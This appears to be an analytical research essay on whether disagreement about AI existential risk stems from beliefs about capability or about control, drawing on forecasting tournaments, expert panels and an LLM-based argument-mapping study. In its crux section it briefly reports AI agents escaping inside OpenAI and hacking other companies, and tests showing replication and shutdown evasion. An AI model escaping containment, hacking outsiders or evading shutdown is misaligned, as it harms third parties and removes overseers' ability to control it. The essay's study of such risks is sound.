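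Ngo wrote summaries of Yudkowsky's position and let him correct them, a simple check that others could copy. In one draft, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky predicted alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that he was describing where current efforts were heading, not declaring that humanity would fail. They agreed to add "on our current trajectory". Without that correction, a reader would have thought Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about control than he had said.

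### Where "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree

Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman. In "AI as Normal Technology", the essay described earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more gradual change. That September, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) included a section on why it was hard to find a middle ground between the two.

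Two months later, the five of them published a joint statement in *Asterisk* with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points of agreement. At a two-day workshop that July, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

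The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. They expected AI to beat most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of that year.

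They also agreed about part of control. Both sides thought that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Neither would let current AI run critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both wanted outside audits, better protection for whistleblowers, and governments that could detect rapid AI progress made in secret.

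These are the main disagreements left:

| Question | "AI 2027" authors | "Normal technology" authors | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, because building it requires slow feedback from the real world | Capability |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI is close to automating AI research | Much less, since people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years | Capability |
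| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Its abilities grow explosively | Bottlenecks outside the lab could prevent this | Capability |
| Can other safeguards make up for poor alignment? | Yes for weaker AI, but they will probably fail as AI becomes superhuman | They will help manage AI's impacts | Control |

Most of what remains is about capability. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the original essay and disputes six of its claims, which divide in a similar way. Three are about how powerful AI can become and how quickly it will develop and spread. Only one, that safeguards are enough without alignment, is directly about control. The other two are about how much attention to give speculative or distant risks.

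But the statement doesn't show that the two sides would agree about control if they agreed about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or stopped being useful. They don't say how likely people would be to keep control in that case. They also consider a more gradual route to strong AGI too far off to plan for. So they haven't answered the conditional question that matters most here, which is how likely people would be to keep control if strong AGI were built.

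### A later chart that leaves out control

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organization with Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor and colleagues explained its outlook with a chart whose two axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think too few people take both seriously. For example, they want to ask how to make clinical trials faster, not just point out that trials will slow down new drugs.

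The first axis is close to the capability belief, but neither axis measures beliefs about control. The axes put many AI executives in the same corner as some of the industry's harshest critics, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome any bottleneck. The two groups could still have opposite beliefs about control.

Their attention to capability has changed more visibly. A footnote in the joint statement quotes Kapoor and Narayanan as saying they rarely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, because they didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. A year later, the new lab's research agenda listed measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement first, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. This doesn't necessarily mean they now think it is more likely, since the footnote also said that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to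 be wrong.

On control, part of their reason for wanting defenses beyond alignment is that they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

### Extracting premises from podcasts

Reading arguments this closely is slow. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, use language models to do it for hundreds of interviews. Their method sorts the premises of each argument by type and looks for the ones on which two people conflict. It doesn't assign probabilities, unlike the earlier attempt to turn texts into Bayesian networks.

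The study covered episodes 1 to 493 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two summaries and wrote a final one. The three models then used the same process to break each final summary into conclusions and premises, adding premises that a guest seemed to rely on without stating.

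This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions, then identified the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The table compares each type's share of the roots with its share of all premises in those arguments.

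| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AIs can stop AIs that go rogue | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence forever would be a "perpetual safety machine" | About 5% | About 4% |

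Guests cited many facts but seldom disagreed about them. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over what causes what or what will happen. Forecasts alone made up nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs, while disputes about AI companions depended more on values.

These categories don't correspond to capability and control. "Governments will regulate AI in time" is a forecast about control, and "more computing power produces smarter AI" is a causal claim about capability. To separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about control, someone would have to relabel each root by subject.

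Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the causal arguments on each side, then matched the two sides' arguments by hand. They concluded that the central disagreement about existential risk is over design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, while pessimists see abilities and failures emerging that nobody foresaw.

The description "design versus emergence" fits some of the arguments better than others because it combines a disagreement about control with one about capability. The leading pessimistic argument, used by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no room for humans. In six optimistic arguments, the reply was that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it rather than letting it evolve, which is a disagreement about control. But ten optimists argued that there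 is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a claim about capability.

Two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed the arguments that models had extracted. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing made up. With an earlier version, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. However, the students judged the arguments against summaries that models had also written, and they checked only the extraction, not the later step of finding where two people disagree.

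One published example suggests that the later step needs checking too. The models found three root disagreements between LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. In the first, LeCun predicts that superintelligence will emerge gradually, while Yampolskiy predicts that AI will keep improving, eventually modify itself and interact with malicious people. Both predictions could be true, so they don't meet the method's requirement that the two claims be incompatible. Yet the models traced four other disagreements back to this one.

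The podcast sample, which pairs optimists with pessimists, also misses people who mainly disagree about priorities. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) mapped published arguments by hand, comparing researchers focused on AI's current social harms with those focused on alignment. They identify the perceived likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one root of the divide, which again combines capability with control. But they also describe a difference in values that would remain if the groups agreed on that likelihood. Researchers focused on current harms tend to prioritize people who already bear most of the burdens, while alignment researchers try to protect as many people as possible, including future generations.

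### Can public arguments replace an adversarial collaboration?

Koçak and colleagues say their method gives bystanders much of the same map as the 2023 adversarial collaboration, without months of work or the participants' cooperation. The results of both suggest that the dispute about existential risk isn't mainly moral, but the podcast map lacks information that is important for separating disagreement about capability from disagreement about control.

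In the 2023 study, the two groups gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100. Someone going by the podcast arguments could easily have expected them to disagree, since so many optimists there doubted that superintelligence was near. The two sources may not contradict each other, because they involved different people, deadlines and levels of AI. But we can't tell from a list of arguments without dates and probabilities.

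The method could also miss differences in how far people trust arguments with many steps, one of the deeper differences suggested by the 2023 study. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they have no separate category for disputes about whether evidence justifies a belief. When they sorted unusual cases by hand, they counted such disputes as evaluative. Someone who rejects AI risk as too speculative could therefore appear to disagree about values.

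Public arguments may not be the ones that convinced the speaker. Podcast guests tailor what they say to the host and audience, just as Yudkowsky chose his arguments for each opponent. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, which could reflect sincere optimism, commercial interest or both. Koçak and colleagues say they study only expressed reasoning, but they defend their finding about values in two ways.

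Koçak and colleagues' first defense is that the models recover unstated premises, including unstated values. But these premises are what a speaker would need to believe for the argument to work, and the speaker may not actually believe them. Their second defense is that the adversarial collaboration independently reached the same conclusion. This is some support, but it wasn't a blind test, because the collaboration's results had been public since 2024 and Koçak and colleagues matched the two sides' arguments themselves.

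A better test would be to run the method on what the 2023 participants wrote and said to each other. If the premises the models marked as roots matched the events participants expected to change their minds, public arguments would be a much more credible substitute for asking people directly.

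## Checking the split against what has happened

The methods so far rely on people's reports of what they believe and what would change their minds. AI progress since 2022 offers a separate check, because it has surprised people on both sides. Strong evidence that capable AI is coming should bring two people's risk estimates together if they disagree mainly about whether it is coming, but not if they disagree mainly about control.

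### What convergence would look like

Suppose progress makes two people certain that capable AI will exist by 2100, and neither changes their conditional risk (the chance of catastrophe given capable AI). The numbers are invented, and the last row uses Ann and Ben from the earlier calculations:

| What they disagreed about | Total risks before | Total risks after | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
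| Capability only (90% and 10%, with the same 20% conditional risk) | 18% and 2% | 20% and 20% | 9 to 1 | 16 to 0 |
| Control only (both 50%, with conditional risks of 40% and 2%) | 20% and 1% | 40% and 2% | 20 to 20 | 19 to 38 |
| Both (Ann and Ben) | 36% and 1.5% | 40% and 5% | 24 to 8 | 34.5 to 35 |

Ann and Ben now agree about capability, yet they are slightly further apart in percentage points. Only the ratio shows that part of their disagreement has gone, so it is the better measure for this check.

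In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of existing by 2100, so becoming certain of it would raise a 0.12% risk estimate to only 0.13%. The concerned group's 20% estimate would rise to about 23%. If a skeptic with those beliefs now reported a 1% risk, greater confidence that powerful AI will exist would explain almost none of the increase. The skeptic might have become less confident about control, or might now think that AI able to overpower humanity, a stricter threshold than "powerful", is more likely.

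But a persistent gap doesn't prove that the dispute is about control. People may have ignored the news, or decided it was irrelevant to the kind of AI that could cause a catastrophe. Faster progress can also change the conditional risk, since it leaves less time to prepare. A proper check therefore needs the same people's beliefs about both capability and control, before and after the surprise.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

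The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded many forecasters' predictions before the outcomes were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. They cover AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on these questions, and that both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

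The AI questions included scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long passages). You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that occurred. That figure may not be exact, because the page gets some of the tournament's other results slightly wrong. For example, it gives the AI experts' median extinction risk as 3.9% instead of 3%.

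The clearest example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The experts predicted that AI would first win a gold medal there in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were off by ten years, and the experts were off by five.

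That fits the theory that low risk estimates came partly from low expectations of AI. If so, the superforecasters should have raised their risk estimates more than the experts since then. But the tournament's risk forecasts date from 2022, and the accuracy of short-run forecasts can't show how either group would estimate the risk now.

Short-run accuracy also doesn't settle which group's risk estimate to trust. The two groups scored about the same overall but differed 8-fold on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, so group accuracy wasn't associated with higher or lower risk estimates. The most accurate individuals could still favor higher or lower estimates, but being right about carbon capture is little evidence that someone is right about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues raised the same problem about their own study, asking how far to trust a group's forecast for 2100 if it turns out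 to be right about 2030.

Later forecasts have repeated the error. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on one set of problems by the time the results came out. This was less surprising than it sounds because, as a commenter pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

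### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

The 2023 study is more useful here because its participants wrote down in advance how each answer would change their risk estimates. Nearly all of its questions run until 2030, so they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. This matters most for the study's best convergent crux, whether evaluators will find that AI can survive on its own, because most of the expected convergence comes from a "no".

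**Novel math problems.** Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. AI counts as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that the key pieces of the solution were "identified using prompts to an AI system". The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance by 2030, and the median skeptic gave it 20%.

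AI has now helped solve two Millennium problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), by the journalist Kai Williams, recounts how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on Hilbert's list. He had worked on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day.

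The panel might have argued over the Riemann proof if it had been the only candidate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites coverage that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with results OpenAI's model mostly produced from a single prompt. But the question allows a person to write the prompts and requires only one qualifying solution, so it's hard to see how the panel could rule "no".

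Few people expected this so soon. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Kai Williams reports that even in a survey from later in 2026, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

So this was a large capability surprise, and both groups had said it would barely change their risk estimates. The skeptics' median estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it didn't, although these medians can come from different people. The skeptics had also thought the event twice as likely as the concerned group did, which is strange if they were calm because they doubted AI's abilities.

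Their answers could instead reflect doubt about capability. A skeptic may think that mathematics is the wrong capability to watch, because an AI that can prove theorems may still be unable to run a factory or a war. Kai Williams raises a similar possibility, that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like math and coding. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion and called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

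**Forecasting skill.** Both groups also estimated the probability that, in 2030, an AI will be more accurate on a set of 100 questions than the median forecast of ten superforecasters. Half the questions would have long data series behind them (such as the price of oil) and half would not (such as a mayoral race in a small town). The concerned group's median was 33% and the skeptics' was 19%.

AI is already close to the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, after winning by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who has been working with an AI forecasting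 company, thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, having argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions.

The crux is unresolved because the test is set for 2030 and a tie wouldn't count. Alexander also lists conditional forecasting, the skill needed to estimate how an event would change the risk of catastrophe, as an unsolved challenge for AI.

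**The rest of the list.** The table gives the status of the major cruxes, with each group's median risk estimate after a "yes" and after a "no":

| Event by 2030 | Status | Concerned (yes / no) | Skeptics (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of the listed math problems | Resolved yes, pending a panel ruling | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI out-forecasts ten superforecasters | Open, nearly tied | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
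| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Ambiguous | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | Open | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | Ambiguous | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Ambiguous | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
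| AI causes two escalating disasters | Open | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| The US adopts at least five of 12 listed AI policies | Open | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Open | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution | Open | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
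| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts extinction risk at 5% or more | Open until a 2030 survey | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

The word "reliably" makes the coding question ambiguous. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code, far more than 10,000, and several independent programs have checked it. But it is a single case, and a formal proof is unusual software because a checker rejects it if any step is wrong.

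The study counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking, so the agents that escaped inside OpenAI and hacked other companies probably meet that part of the question about disabling an AI. But the question also requires the developer to have tried to disable or destroy the system, and stopping one run of a model may not count. Researchers have reported parts of the behavior described in the question about replication and shutdown evasion in tests, but that question requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities in realistic conditions.

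The question about AI that writes AI also has a strict condition. Developers' use of AI to speed up their own research doesn't meet it, because they asked for the help.

One of the control questions looks unlikely to resolve "yes". It concerns five alignment researchers: Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah. Soares co-wrote a 2025 book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Christiano recently put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers go as fast as they can. If neither halves his estimate, the other three would all have to halve theirs for the question to resolve "yes".

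The last two columns of the table test the split. After a "yes" on math, forecasting or coding, the two groups' medians would still be at least 130 times apart. The answers that would bring them closest are the two disasters (13 times apart), the alignment solution (20) and the evaluators' finding (25). The disasters and the alignment solution concern harm and control, while the evaluators' finding combines capability with control. So by the participants' own account, progress in AI's skills alone would not close the gap, although they were only predicting how they would react.

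### How timelines have moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is the best source of repeated forecasts by the same people. In its first wave, in summer 2025, members estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The panel answered the question again in the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who took part in both waves:

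| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further than the experts. A disagreement about capability should narrow like this when progress is surprising. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

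In the eighth wave, the two groups also had nearly the same expectations of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, as judged by most of the panel. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The first wave's impact question wasn't about AGI, so these dates don't show a change, but they can serve as a baseline for later comparisons.

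On one measure, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median superforecaster expects AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert expects it by 2030. Both groups may still be underestimating progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate would be ones that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

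If beliefs about capability had produced most of the risk gap in 2022, experts and superforecasters should now report similar risks. We can't confirm this from the panel's answers. The impact scale doesn't measure control, because AI could matter as much as agriculture whether or not people stay in charge of it. The panel was first asked about catastrophe a wave later, so there are no earlier answers to compare. Its experts are also a different group from the tournament's.

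The AI Impacts surveys are the closest thing to a repeated risk question. Their risk estimates held steady as timelines shortened, but the surveys mostly compare two groups of respondents and don't follow individuals over time.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast dates far more than the typical panel member did. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

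That is a change in his capability belief. An AI's success in mathematics doesn't show whether people can control it, so the main reason for his control belief to change would be the shorter time left to prepare. Two weeks later, when he hosted the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, Patel still left open how superintelligent AIs would treat people. Without control estimates from before and after his capability belief changed, we can't tell whether his control belief changed too.

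Ege Erdil had seen the same mathematical results and still expected a longer wait. He gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave these estimates on a single occasion, with no matching estimate for control, so they don't show whether either belief changed. They do show that people can still disagree about capability after a spectacular result. Someone who thinks success at proofs is good evidence about everything else AI will do should update far more on such a result than someone who doesn't.

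### Why control is harder to check

The math crux was easy to settle. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed with two independent tools that it proved the right statement. A skeptic and a worried alignment researcher could each run the same check and get the same answer.

The control questions on the 2023 list have nothing like this. A panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether an alignment solution exists, and another question is whether five researchers have become less worried. Even a clear incident can count as either a failure of alignment or a success for oversight.

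Being good at forecasting capability may not make someone good at forecasting control either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by Kokotajlo. The technical predictions mostly held up, including the shift from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is one forecaster's record, but it is a reason to be cautious about anyone's, because the control belief includes how society will respond, which depends on the things he found hardest to predict.

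The most useful next step would be to survey the 22 participants in the 2023 study again. Their original forecasts are on record, and they have since seen a capability surprise that most of them had thought unlikely. It would take each of them minutes to estimate the chance of powerful AI by 2100 and the chance of catastrophe if it exists. If the skeptics' overall estimates of the risk of catastrophe had risen, comparing these two answers with their original forecasts would show which belief had changed.
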